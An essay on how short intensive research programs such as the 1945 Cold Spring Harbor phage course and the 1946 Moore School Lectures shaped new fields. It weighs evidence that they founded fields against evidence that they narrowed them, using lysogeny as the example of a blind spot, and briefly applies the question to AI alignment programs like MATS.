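# How short intensive research programs shape new scientific fields, and what alignment can learn from them

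## What a short research program is and how a field forms

A short research program is a course, workshop or fellowship in which a selected group, called a cohort, works intensively on one subject for a few weeks to a few months. Scientists have long used such programs to teach new techniques and draw newcomers into a subject, and some trace their field's origin to one. Molecular biologists, for instance, often point to the phage course, a summer course on the viruses that infect bacteria. The physicist Max Delbrück first organised it at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1945, and Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, calls it instrumental in shaping the field. People disagree about how much a few weeks of shared work can do for a whole field, and part of the disagreement is about what a field is and how one forms.

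Short programs differ from other ways of bringing researchers together in their length and selection. A conference gathers more people for less time. NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference, lasts about a week, and most of its thousands of attendees come to present finished work or hear about other people's. A doctorate ties a student closely to one supervisor for years. A biology PhD at an American university, for example, usually takes five years or more, most of it spent in a single laboratory.

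A permanent institute has staff, a building and a budget that outlast any group of visitors. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) at Stanford University has hosted resident fellows for some 70 years, and it also runs short programs. According to CASBS's *Summer Institutes Help Build and Push Fields*, it began inviting early-career scholars to summer institutes in 1977. Most lasted six weeks, though later ones typically lasted two. More than 20 of these institutes brought in some 400 people from over 170 universities and colleges. Woody Powell, who has directed several, calls them critical to building or reviving many lines of social science, and points to participants who went on to lead their fields. His examples don't show how many of those participants would have done so anyway. If they already differed from their peers when they applied, their later success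 may reflect this selection effect rather than the program.

### Fields, agendas, taste and blind spots

A field is a group of researchers who share problems, methods, training and a name, and who recognise one another as colleagues. These features can develop at different times. People can work on the same problem for years before their field has a name, and a name can catch on while researchers still disagree about methods. So when a field began depends a good deal on which feature a historian counts.

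A group's research agenda is the set of problems and methods it treats as the ones to work on. Research taste is judgment about which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing, and it is harder to write down. For example, two chemists with the same agenda may see the same odd measurement, and one will stop other work to investigate it while the other assumes the equipment is faulty.

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician, gave an early account of how groups come to share such judgments. He argued in the 1930s that small groups in intense and lasting exchange develop a "thought style", which guides the problems they choose, the standards they apply and even the way they write, according to *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017). Fleck's term covers both agenda and taste, but it helps to separate the two when studying short programs.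 A program can set an agenda through a reading list and a set of projects without much changing anyone's taste. Conversely, a former participant may abandon the projects within a year but still judge results by the standards learned there.

A blind spot is something important to a field's own questions that its shared agenda or methods lead it to ignore. It differs from a topic that the field knows about and has put off. Suppose a family plans its first holiday abroad using the packing list from its holidays at home. The parents cross out sunscreen because they would rather buy it when they arrive, so they have only postponed it. Nobody notices that one of the passports has expired, because a list written for domestic trips doesn't mention passports. That is a blind spot, and checking the list more carefully would not reveal it. A neighbour who travels abroad might notice the problem quickly.

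Anyone who claims that a field missed a topic needs to show that researchers overlooked it rather than postponed it. If a lecture or grant proposal from the time names the topic and gives a reason for waiting, they postponed it. A postponed topic can still become a blind spot if newcomers learn the field's list of problems but not why the founders left that topic off. Any specialisation brings some loss of this kind. Hackett and colleagues note that disciplines gain knowledge by concentrating on particular subjects and methods, which leaves many problems between or outside them.

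### Mullins's four stages

Hackett and colleagues draw on several decades of sociology to describe how new fields tend to form. Researchers in different places take up similar problems without knowing of one another, and publish in scattered journals. They discover their common interest through those publications and start to correspond and meet. As they interact more, they argue, and gradually they agree on problems, definitions and techniques.

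The sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the scientists around Delbrück to model how a specialty forms in definite stages. He tracked four kinds of tie between scientists: serious discussion of current research, co-authorship, apprenticeship (a teacher trains and sponsors a student) and colleagueship (two scientists work in the same laboratory). The pattern of these ties shows which stage a group has reached. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, explains and critiques the model in detail.

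A field starts with what Mullins called a paradigm group, two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way and may not be in touch. Before molecular biology existed, biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers were trying to work out the structure and function of large biological molecules, with no particular contact between them. A network forms when some of these scientists begin to talk regularly, in twos and threes, and to recruit one another. The links come and go, and few of the scientists think of themselves as members of a group. The group develops no further unless there is a research breakthrough at this stage.

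A cluster is more stable and more self-aware. It normally has three or more researchers with doctorates, along with their graduate students, at one or a few institutions. Members and outsiders have a name for it, and it develops its own culture. To become a cluster, a group needs a leader, a supportive institution, substantial problems to work on and some luck. A cluster becomes a specialty once it has a regular process for training people and recruiting them into posts that institutions recognise as belonging to that specialty. By then its successful students have taken jobs elsewhere, and much of the community spirit has gone. Mullins thought that most groups never affect the course of science.

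In this model, the short program comes between the network and the cluster, as a substitute for slow apprenticeship. Mullins wrote that Delbrück realised in the early 1940s that by the usual route he "would not have sufficient students soon enough to maintain the momentum" of discoveries that he and the biologist Salvador Luria had already made. Delbrück used the summer course to bring people in faster. This was all the more useful because phage workers did not stay long. Mullins found high turnover even among the earliest members, and over forty per cent of the group were physicists by training. On this account, the course sped up a group that already had its original idea, a problem and some results.

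Harvey objects that Mullins reconstructed the group after the event. People identified "the phage group" as a unit only later, so a historian who starts from that label already knows which contacts turned out to matter. Harvey also doubts that the stages happen on their own. Delbrück, Leo Szilard and other physicists had decided in 1933–34 that the future of their area lay in taking over part of biology, and they recruited with that plan in mind. Mullins also applied the model to American sociology, and Harvey judged the account of the Chicago sociologists seriously inaccurate. The objection about hindsight matters for short programs because historians who work backwards from a successful field are likely to see its summer course as decisive and to miss the courses that led nowhere.

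### Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific movements

Mullins paid little attention to opponents. For Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, opposition is part of the definition: a scientific or intellectual movement is a collective effort to pursue a research program that other members of the discipline resist. Such a movement is political in the sense that it seeks to change who gets the posts, the attention and the money. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) sets out the four propositions at the core of the theory, which in plain words are these:

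- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the dominant tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as jobs, funding and organisational support.
- Its chances improve with its access to "micromobilization contexts", the local settings in which its members have sustained contact with potential recruits.
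- Its success depends on how well its members present their ideas in terms that speak to the concerns of people already in the field.

Short programs belong under the third proposition. Frickel and Gross list research retreats among the recruiting settings, along with laboratories, conferences and academic departments. A course of several weeks fits well because it puts recruits in daily contact with the movement's leaders and takes them away from departments where its opponents may dominate. It can also fall under the fourth proposition if the teachers use the time to work out how to explain the movement to outsiders. But in their theory, retreats are no more important than the other settings. A movement that controls a few good departments might not need one, and a course whose organisers can offer neither prestige nor money may not attract any important recruits.

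Scott Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances for them, and that good new ideas are necessary but not sufficient. If Frickel is right, an agenda's spread through a well-run program is weak evidence that it is sound.

The theory is better grounded than Mullins's model in one respect, because Frickel and Gross studied failed movements as well as successful ones, but its propositions are still imprecise. Understanding Society argues that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of conditions that help or hinder movements, with only a sketch of the mechanisms behind them. Frickel told Muehlhauser that researchers can learn little about the broader forces at work from case studies alone, and called for comparisons across disciplines, countries and periods.

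The Resilience Alliance is a network of environmental scientists who set out to change ecology. Its members met by invitation in small groups in remote places, a practice they called "island time". The sociologists John Parker and Edward Hackett studied the group over several years, and Ecological Sociology's *Island Time, the Resilience Alliance and Scientific Change* (2012) reprints their summary. They found that these brief, intense meetings fuelled creative work and drove the movement forward. But the members' emotional bonds made scepticism from outsiders more likely and harder for the group to manage. Growth in membership and diversity could also erode the intimacy behind the group's early successes. Parker (2025) expanded the work into a book, *Island Time*, based on fifteen years of fieldwork.

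Even shorter meetings may have strong effects. Hackett and colleagues describe "synthesis groups" of about five to fifteen experts who work in isolation for several days, and credit them with results that take other groups months or years. But all these meetings brought together people who had expertise to contribute. A program for newcomers, who have less knowledge to draw on in discussions, could work quite differently.

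### Three views and the questions that divide them

One view is that short programs create fields, because a few weeks of intensive work can produce colleagues, methods and standards without which the field would have formed much later or not at all. Another is that they narrow fields, because participants who learn the same agenda and taste keep the same blind spots when they train their successors in their later posts. A third is that programs mostly gather people already doing the work and give that work a name. The usual example is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers gave artificial intelligence its name.

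The same history can support more than one of these views. Blue Skies and Bench Space, a history of cancer research, reports that the phage summer school aimed to send participants home as "fully indoctrinated phage group members", and that almost every lineage in American molecular biology leads back to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey. An admirer will read this as the founding of a field, a critic will object to the word "indoctrinated", and a sceptic will point out that Delbrück and Luria made their first discoveries before the course existed.

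Better evidence on three questions would help settle whether short programs found new fields or narrow them. The first is whether programs cause collaborations that would not otherwise have happened. If the participants would have found one another anyway, the case that programs found fields is much weaker. The second is whether programs make people think alike, a process called homogenization. The claim that programs narrow fields depends on it, but a new field also needs some homogenization, because people who share no methods can hardly build on each other's results. The third question, whether early agreement is harmful, is therefore the hardest. Hackett and colleagues report that researchers in fields with high consensus have more funding, autonomy and collaboration, while fields with low consensus keep a wider variety of theories. Neither condition is plainly better for a new field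 when researchers do not yet know which of its theories are right.

AI alignment is in that position. It is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and avoid harmful aims. The field is young, its members disagree about which problems matter most, and many of them enter through programs of about three months, of which MATS is among the best known. Such programs may build working relationships that would otherwise take a scattered field years to form, or they may mainly attract people who would have entered the field anyway. If participants adopt their mentors' agendas and taste, the field's range of approaches could shrink before anyone knows which are worth keeping. That range depends on how many distinct agendas the field pursues and how evenly it spreads its people and money across them. The number of entrants makes this risk more serious, because today's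 participants may mentor later cohorts, and researchers who share a blind spot may struggle to find it in one another's work.

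## The case that short programs found fields

The phage course is the best example for the view that short programs create fields. Its first class, in 1945, had six students. By 1969, when Delbrück shared a Nobel Prize with Luria and Hershey, taking the course had become the "sine qua non" for a phage biologist, according to *Delbruck*, an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, writes that the course and its successors taught new methods through hands-on practice, students took those methods to laboratories around the world, and the discoveries that followed gave rise to molecular biology. Whether Maloy is right depends on what students learned to do in three weeks and whether they could have learned it elsewhere.

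### Why phage suited a physicist's questions

A phage (short for bacteriophage) is a tiny particle made of protein and nucleic acid in about equal parts (Hayes 1993, *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*). When a single phage infects a bacterium, the cell bursts some 30 minutes later and releases a hundred or more new ones. Genes also copy themselves, and in the 1930s nobody knew how. The geneticist H. J. Muller had suggested in 1922 that phage might be the simplest model for studying genes.

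Delbrück turned from theoretical physics to biology after the physicist Niels Bohr speculated that living things might hold a paradox like the one physicists had found in the atom. In 1937 he went to Caltech to learn genetics from its fruit-fly researchers, but found their jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time. Emory Ellis, who was studying phage there, showed him simple equipment and a few growth curves. Delbrück later recalled seeing a chance to do "simple experiments on something like atoms in biology", and he asked to join Ellis.

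A phage experiment took hours and produced numbers large enough for statistics. It also needed little chemistry, which Delbrück had never studied. An experiment that he and Luria published in 1943 shows what phage could reveal about bacteria. When phage attacks a bacterial culture, nearly all the cells die, but a few survive and start resistant colonies. Biologists disagreed about whether contact with the phage made these cells resistant or whether they had already mutated. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and then exposing them all to phage. If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so the cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. If mutation causes it, the number of survivors depends on when the mutation occurs. A mutant that appears ten divisions before exposure leaves about 1,000 resistant descendants,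 while one that appears one division before leaves two. A few cultures should then have far more survivors than the rest, and that is what Luria and Delbrück found. Hayes calls the paper the first real evidence that bacteria inherit their traits through genes.

Two years before the first course, then, the phage workers had an important result but very few colleagues.

### Three weeks at the bench

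The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) explains that the phage course was held because, although phage research had aroused some interest among biologists, the number who really knew its techniques was "exceedingly limited". The association, which ran the laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, sent an outline to people who might want to come. It told them to plan no other work for the three weeks and announced an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. It listed no biology among the prerequisites. An experienced bacteriologist might therefore fail a test that a physicist who had never handled a bacterium could pass. The organisers were selecting people for their way of working before the teaching began.

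The course ran from 23 July to 11 August. Students spent half of every Monday, Wednesday and Friday at the bench, and used half of the days in between to evaluate and discuss their results. On the first day they watched phage destroy a culture, counted the particles in a sample and isolated a new phage from faeces. Over the next sessions they bred resistant bacteria and sorted phages into groups by testing which resistant strains each could still attack. The ninth and last session brought these newcomers to a problem that Delbrück, their teacher, had not solved. They infected bacteria with two different phages at once. Delbrück had found that only one of the two would multiply, but that summer he was beginning to study some puzzling exceptions.

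Much of the work depended on counting plaques. A student diluted a sample by a known amount, mixed it with bacteria and spread the mixture on a dish of nutrient jelly. The bacteria grew into a cloudy layer, but wherever a phage had landed, its descendants killed the surrounding cells and left a clear spot, or plaque, visible to the naked eye. If a tenth of a millilitre from a sample diluted ten-million-fold produced 150 plaques, the original sample held about 15 billion active phages per millilitre. One slip in the arithmetic could make that figure wrong by a factor of ten, which is one good reason for the admission test.

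Delbrück did not invent this technique. *From plaques to pocks*, a history of virus counting, traces it to Félix d'Hérelle, an early phage researcher, and credits the Australian Macfarlane Burnet with confirming its theoretical basis and improving it. Gunther Stent, who took the course in 1948, later wrote that plaque counting probably did more than anything else to make the "extraordinary development" of phage research possible, according to *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means*.

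The one-step growth experiment used plaque counts to measure how long a phage takes to multiply and how many copies it makes. Ellis and Delbrück had refined it in a 1939 paper, and researchers still use it. *Defeating Antibiotic- and Phage-Resistant Enterococcus faecalis Using a Phage Cocktail in Vitro*, a medical study that based its protocol on theirs, went through these steps:

- The researchers mixed about ten million phages with a billion bacteria in each millilitre, and waited ten minutes for infection to take place.
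- They diluted the mixture 10,000-fold, so that newly released phages would rarely meet another bacterium and start a second round.
- They took samples at intervals, from 20 minutes to two hours after adding the phage, and counted the plaques that each sample produced.

The ratio in the first step matters because the experiment should follow one phage in one cell. If phages attach at random, with an average of m per cell, the share of cells that receive none is e^(−m), and the share that receive exactly one is m × e^(−m). With one phage for every hundred bacteria, m is 0.01, and only about one infected cell in 200 receives more than one phage. Delbrück brought this kind of statistics to the study of the phage life cycle, which is why he wanted students who were comfortable with exponential functions.

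At first the plaque count stays flat, because an infected cell makes only one plaque, however many phages are forming inside it. When the cells burst, every released phage can make its own plaque, so the count climbs steeply and then levels off. The length of the flat stretch is the latent period. The ratio between the two levels is the average yield, so a rise from 40 plaques to 4,000 means each infected cell released about 100 phages.

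Students at Cold Spring Harbor did this experiment three times. They made a rough attempt in the fifth session and a precise one in the seventh, and in the eighth they infected each cell with several phages. They spent the next half-day going over the results together, which also taught them how good a measurement had to be to convince Delbrück. Hayes recalls that his favourite response to a new finding was "I don't believe a word of it". This was training in research taste, which the laboratory's director later counted among the benefits of its courses. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968), future leaders of biology had often "learned what was important to do, and went back home to do so".

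### The phage treaty

Skilled workers still could not build on one another's results if each studied a different virus. Until 1944 most phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves and whatever bacteria those strains would infect. When two laboratories reported different latent periods, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or the viruses differed. Delbrück therefore negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, under which researchers would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. These organisms were the group's standard material, which all members agreed to use so that they could compare results.

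The geneticists Milislav Demerec and Ugo Fano had concluded that the mutations that make strain B resistant to different phages occur independently of one another. The 1945 annual report describes how Joseph Reynolds, one of Delbrück's assistants on the course, tested this more rigorously that summer. He exposed the bacteria to one phage after another until he had a strain with five separate mutations that resisted all seven phages. The steps matched those that Demerec and Fano had described, and most occurred about as often as in the original strain. Reynolds could check their conclusion in a summer because he had the same viruses and the same bacterium. The strain with four mutations resisted every phage in the set except T6, so researchers could also use it to identify T6 quickly.

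Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student on the course, had a harder time with a phage from outside the set. It formed plaques only if the jelly contained enough broth and salt, and she struggled to grow it in quantity. By the end of the summer she knew nothing detailed about its other properties, though a rough test suggested it was not closely related to the seven. The treaty spared most newcomers this sort of work. It also discouraged them from studying viruses that were hard to grow, though their group was too small to study everything.

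Luria and Delbrück were partly lucky in their choice of bacterium for their 1943 experiment. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that biologists have since discovered more ways bacteria resist phage. With another strain, the results might have been harder to interpret. A group that agrees early on standard material takes a similar risk, because it has to choose before it knows enough to judge the options well.

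An agreement among a few established researchers would not have lasted long if newcomers had kept isolating their own viruses. The course helped it last, because students who learned their techniques on the standard phages had good reason to keep using those phages. Each new user also made the set more useful to the others. Most of the group's work eventually concentrated on two of the seven phages, T2 and T4, according to Engineering and Science.

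### How students became teachers

The second course, in 1946, had twelve students. They worked in pairs to save materials, and the Long Island Biological Association (1946) reported that this was "of great benefit to all" because the students taught one another. The standard of work was much higher than the year before, and Delbrück added more advanced experiments. Several students stayed for the rest of the summer to do small research projects, as some had in 1945. This let them use the methods on a question of their own while experienced phage workers were still nearby.

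One of the twelve was Mark Adams, a bacteriologist at New York University. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948), he was teaching the course two years later with an assistant from his university. He added experiments on antibodies and ultraviolet light, and seminars in which Luria and other researchers presented current work. Delbrück had been the main instructor for only three summers, and from the fourth the course could continue without him. Mullins thought a specialty needs this kind of regular training.

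Former students also sent others to the course. The physicist Leo Szilard took it in 1947, when he was already a professor at the University of Chicago. Lark (2015) recalls how Szilard decided over lunch that Lark, who was looking for a job in biology, needed a summer course instead. Szilard suggested either the phage course or one in Pacific Grove, California. Lark chose phage, and Adams accepted him. Luria taught his own phage course at the University of Illinois, with two teaching assistants for eight students.

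Annual meetings kept these people in touch. Delbrück organised the first in Nashville in 1947, and eight people came. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and continued there every year until 1981, with hundreds of participants. By 1951 the laboratory also offered a course on bacterial genetics, and the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1953) lists a third course, on the cell structure of microorganisms. Delbrück wanted the group to be open, like Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. He wanted members to tell one another what they were doing and thinking, without worrying about who got the credit. Such openness is much easier among people who have spent a summer together and use the same viruses.

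### What the numbers show

Hayes reports that the course ran for 26 successive years from 1945 and that well over 400 people took it. Of some 130 students in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That many recruits could transform a field whose first meeting drew only eight people.

But a selection effect may explain much of these figures. The students had responded to an announcement about phage, were prepared to pass a mathematics test and gave up three weeks of their summer. Of the 47 people who took the first four courses, 30 were already active researchers with doctorates, and most of the others were graduate students. The first class included a professor of bacteriology, Stuart Mudd, who sat on the association's board of directors.

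A fair test would compare the students with similar people who wanted to come but could not, such as applicants turned away for lack of space. If 20 per cent of that group became phage workers anyway, the course would account for only about 4 of the 30. If only 5 per cent did, the course would account for more than 20. Hayes gives no such comparison, and he concludes cautiously that the course must at least have confirmed the students' initial interest.

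Individual careers are just as hard to interpret. Seymour Benzer was in the physics department at Purdue University when he took the course in 1948, and he later used phage to work out the internal structure of the gene. It is hard to tell how much the course caused his change of subject, because he must already have been curious about biology to enrol. Several physicists of his generation had become interested through Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?*, which publicised Delbrück's early ideas about the gene. James Watson, who later helped discover the structure of DNA, became a phage researcher by the traditional route, as Luria's doctoral student. He did research at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1948, but he is not on that year's list of students. The counts can also miss part of the course's influence, because a student who took plaque counting back to another branch of biology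 would not appear among the thirty.

Burnet and Martin Schlesinger did highly original phage work before Delbrück, and Hayes thinks it laid the foundation for modern research. But Schlesinger died in 1936, Burnet changed fields soon afterwards, and neither left followers. Ellis went back to studying tumours after a year with Delbrück. Good results and a good method had therefore been available for some time without producing a lasting community. This is better evidence for the course than the number of its graduates, but it is still weak, because Delbrück differed from his predecessors in many other ways, including his long career in the subject, his gift for leadership and his partnership with Luria.

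### Summers's model of how disciplines form

The historian and molecular biologist William Summers, in *The American Phage Group* (2023), treats the group as a model of how disciplines form. According to Yale University Press's description of the book, he claims that the group's new "framework of research commitments" became the foundation of molecular biology. Mullins had traced the ties between the group's members. Summers pays more attention to what they agreed to do, and on this view a discipline begins when enough people accept the same commitments about what to study and how.

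The final chapter of William C. Summers's *The American Phage Group* emphasises work across disciplines, the choice of phage as the right tool at the right time, and the value of quantitative thinking, according to Arun's (2024) review. The phage course put all three into practice. Its students came from physics, chemistry and biology, worked with phage every day, and had to do calculations to finish the exercises. If Summers's model is correct, a short course can help found a discipline by making the practices a few people are committed to routine for many others.

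Because the model rests on a single success, it cannot show which of these features were necessary. Summers stresses how much the group's development depended on circumstance. Arun also doubts that the book's subtitle, which calls the group the founders of molecular biology, fits its argument that many others contributed. He notes that the group excluded lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside its host, because it interfered with their agenda. Historians still dispute how much of molecular biology came from phage research. The course's place within phage research is much clearer, and the case that it founded a field is most convincing there.

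### The Moore School Lectures

A course on computers, held a year after the first phage course, suggests that the pattern was not limited to biology. The Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania had just built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, and was designing its successor, EDVAC. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant on the project, described EDVAC's logical design in his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. The report circulated widely, and soon more people wanted to learn about the machines than the school could easily host, so it decided to teach a selected group together, with money from the US Army and Navy.

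The timing was fortunate, because the team was breaking up. ENIAC's inventors, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, had left in March 1946 after a dispute over patents and started a company. Other members were following von Neumann to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. People from these two groups gave most of the lectures.

The course lasted eight weeks, from 8 July to the end of August 1946. The school invited 28 students, all experienced engineers or mathematicians. They came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the National Bureau of Standards, military laboratories and companies such as General Electric. Bell Telephone Laboratories sent Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory. David Rees of Manchester and Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge came from England. The students attended lectures of one to three hours on weekdays, and usually kept the afternoons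 for informal seminars. The subjects included circuits for addition and multiplication, memory devices, the reliability of parts and the mathematics of rounding errors.

The most important idea they learned was the stored program. To give ENIAC a new task, its operators had to reconfigure large plugboards by hand. EDVAC would instead keep its instructions as numbers, in the same memory as the data. Its operators could then change the task by loading different numbers, and the machine could modify its own instructions as it ran. The lecturers had not planned to cover ENIAC, whose design they already considered obsolete. But it was the only electronic digital computer then working, so the students petitioned to see it, and the school added several lectures and a demonstration.

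Wilkes built one of the first stored-program computers. He began designing it on the ship back to England and named it EDSAC in tribute to EDVAC, according to The Independent's *Maurice Wilkes*. EDSAC ran its first successful program on 6 May 1949. Cambridge University's *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026) reports that the machine followed all of EDVAC's key principles and that the university's researchers were using it several years before EDVAC was fully working. Ahmed's *Cambridge Computing* calls EDSAC the first stored-program computer to enter regular service, though some histories say a machine at Manchester was first.

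But Wilkes is weaker evidence for the course than he first appears, because von Neumann's report had convinced him before the lectures began. He read it in a single night in May 1946, two months before the course. He recognised it "at once as the real thing" and never really doubted afterwards how computers would develop, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Maurice Vincent Wilkes*. Because he had trouble getting a berth, he didn't arrive until mid-August and missed more than half of the course, which did not greatly worry him. He also already knew about mercury delay lines, which EDSAC used as memory, from his wartime work on radar. According to the Cambridge booklet, von Neumann presented his report at the lectures, but it had been in circulation for a year by then. The lectures could still add practical detail about circuits and components, and let Wilkes meet people who had built a working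 machine.

The case is stronger for the other participants. They and their institutions took part in many of the main computer projects of the following years. The National Bureau of Standards, which sent three students, built SEAC and SWAC, and engineers from MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory built Whirlwind. The success of the lectures also prompted Harvard to hold the first computer conference in January 1947. Selection matters here too, since an organisation that sends engineers to a summer course on computers probably has plans to build one. But the course may have influenced what they built, even if it did not decide whether they built anything. The participants all heard about the stored program at the same time, from the people who had developed it, and before most had committed to another design. According to Cambridge University, nearly all computers since have kept programs and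 data in the same memory. The design had great advantages and might well have won anyway, but the lectures probably shortened the period in which each group would have tried something different.

### What the two courses have in common

Both courses taught a method that students could use as soon as they got home. The phage techniques required only dishes, bacteria and careful arithmetic. The Moore School's students needed far more money and equipment, but they left with a design and a good idea of the parts. The teachers had done the difficult early work before each course began, so the students could spend their time learning to extend it.

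The students also had common material to work on. Phage researchers shared seven viruses and a strain of bacteria, and they had to use the same organisms because otherwise they could not compare their measurements. Computer builders shared the EDVAC design, but they could change a great deal and still learn from one another. Wilkes, for example, chose simple, conservative components to have a working machine sooner.

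Finally, students passed on what they had learned. At Cold Spring Harbor they taught later courses and sent their own protégés. The Moore School never needed to repeat its lectures, partly because its students ran projects that trained others. Cambridge, for instance, started Britain's first diploma in computer science in 1953 and taught it on EDSAC. Printed material also helped. The Moore School published its lectures in four volumes in 1948, and Maloy credits laboratory manuals with spreading Cold Spring Harbor's methods to people who had never attended the courses.

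An intensive course is not enough to found a field. Cold Spring Harbor now offers 30 advanced courses, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor*, and many cover subjects that were well established before their courses began, such as cancer and neurobiology. The phage course and the Moore School Lectures came at an unusual moment, when a few people had a method that worked, many others wanted to learn it, and universities did not yet teach it.

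## The case that short programs leave important things out

The phage workers made quick progress partly because they all studied the same seven viruses in the same strain of bacterium. Critics object to this restriction because a student who works only with those organisms cannot see anything that the organisms do not do. Bertani (2004) writes in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* that careful limits on material, techniques and terms help laboratories, and successive generations of scientists, work together constructively, but that excessive limits stifle new areas and delay some discoveries. Bertani's example is lysogeny, in which a bacterium passes a dormant phage on to its descendants.

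### What the T phages could not show

Lysogenic bacteria carry a dormant phage but look healthy and divide normally. Now and then the phage in one cell becomes active, multiplies and bursts the cell. *Lysogenic Induction*, a chapter in a Cold Spring Harbor monograph, explains that the neighbouring cells survive because lysogenic bacteria are immune to the phage they carry. A researcher can therefore watch the culture for years without noticing anything odd. To reveal the phage, the researcher has to add a second strain that doesn't carry it and see whether those bacteria die.

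The seven standard phages generally kill the cells they infect. A student using them could learn only about cells that burst, however often they repeated the one-step growth experiment. More careful measurement would not have revealed dormant phages, because no infected cell survived to pass one on.

The gap mattered to the group's own question about how genes copy themselves. Bertani describes lysogeny as the place "where infection meets heredity", because a lysogenic bacterium copies a virus's genes along with its own and passes both to its descendants.

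### Lysogeny before the phage group

Biologists had been arguing about lysogeny for about 20 years before the first phage course. André Lwoff, the French biologist who largely settled the argument, told its history in his Nobel lecture, *Interaction among Virus, Cell, and Organism* (1965). In 1925 the immunologist Jules Bordet wrote that the ability to produce phage was part of a lysogenic bacterium's heredity. But he did not think phage was a virus. He thought the bursting of the cells was a normal bacterial function gone wrong.

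Macfarlane Burnet and Margot McKie began to study lysogenic *Salmonella* in Australia in 1929. They could detect phage in only about one bacterium in a thousand, yet every bacterium could have descendants that produced it, so the rest had to be carrying the phage in some hidden form. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman tested this by breaking lysogenic bacteria open with an enzyme, and found no new phage particles inside. They concluded in 1936 that the bacteria carried something like a gene, from which a phage could later develop.

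According to *The Contributions*, a history of the French work (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017), this evidence was strong but not decisive. Nobody could yet grow lysogenic bacteria in a culture entirely free of phage particles, so a sceptic could always suspect contamination. Counting the phages in a whole culture could not settle the matter either. If 100 bacteria produced 100 phages, each bacterium might have secreted one and gone on living, or a single bacterium might have burst and released all 100.

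Eugène Wollman saw that he needed to follow single bacteria. Under the German occupation he lost his laboratory and the right to publish, and he took refuge in Lwoff's laboratory. He planned to do the experiment there with a micromanipulator, an instrument for handling single cells under a microscope. In December 1943 the French police arrested the Wollmans at the institute on behalf of the Nazis. Both died at Auschwitz.

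### Why Delbrück's group left it out

Delbrück did not believe in lysogeny. Most microbiologists of the 1940s also denied that it existed, according to Loison and colleagues, who draw on the work of the historian Charles Galperin. Lwoff recalled that by 1949 the American school had "condemned lysogeny" and made it a heresy. Arun, drawing on Summers's book, reports a more strategic reason for the rejection, that lysogeny interfered with the group's agenda.

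The two explanations can both be true, but they describe different mistakes. Delbrück misjudged the evidence for lysogeny if he thought it came from contaminated cultures, and he put off studying lysogeny if he thought it might be real but would complicate the group's work. Either way, he had noticed the evidence. In June 1948 he gave a talk on phage at a colloquium in Paris where Phyllis Rountree spoke about lysogeny.

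But a physicist among his students who learned phage work in three weeks, using only viruses that kill the bacteria they infect, would have had no reason to ask whether some viruses do not. If the teachers mentioned lysogeny only as an old error, or not at all, the students would have overlooked what their teachers had chosen to set aside. It is hard to say how often this happened, because a student who never thought of a question leaves no record of it.

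### Lwoff's experiments

Lwoff had known about the problem of lysogeny since the early 1920s, when Eugène Wollman tried to interest him in it. He met Delbrück's group at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium in 1946 and, according to Hayes, "swallowed everything with enthusiasm", but he was working on other things. He turned to lysogeny in 1949, after finishing his research on protozoa and after the 1948 colloquium had renewed his interest. He later denied that Delbrück's disbelief had been his main reason.

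He and his assistant Antoinette Gutmann used an unusually large strain of *Bacillus megaterium*, which suited work under a microscope. They placed one lysogenic bacterium in a tiny drop of liquid and waited for it to divide. Then they moved one of the daughters to a fresh drop and tested the old liquid for phage. They repeated this for 19 generations. No phage appeared, but the last bacteria were still lysogenic.

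This ruled out the idea that phages merely stuck to the outside of the cells. Those phages would be split between the daughter cells at each division and never replaced, so for every descendant to have one after 19 divisions, the first bacterium would have needed 2^19, or 524,288, which is impossible. The bacteria had to carry the ability to make phage inside them and pass it on.

In other drops, a bacterium burst in less than a second and released about 72 phages on average. This showed, as whole-culture counts could not, that a lysogenic bacterium releases its phages all at once when it dies rather than secreting them while it grows. Lwoff and Gutmann had most of these answers by October 1949, within about two months. Lwoff named the dormant form the prophage.

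They also noticed that several bacteria in the same short chain often burst together, as if something in their surroundings had set them off. With Louis Siminovitch and Niels Kjeldgaard, Lwoff tried to trigger the bursting with one chemical after another, without success. He finally put the bacteria under an ultraviolet lamp. They kept growing for 45 minutes, and then almost all of them burst, each releasing about a hundred phages. Bacteria without a prophage did not burst like this after the same treatment, so the light alone could not explain the deaths.

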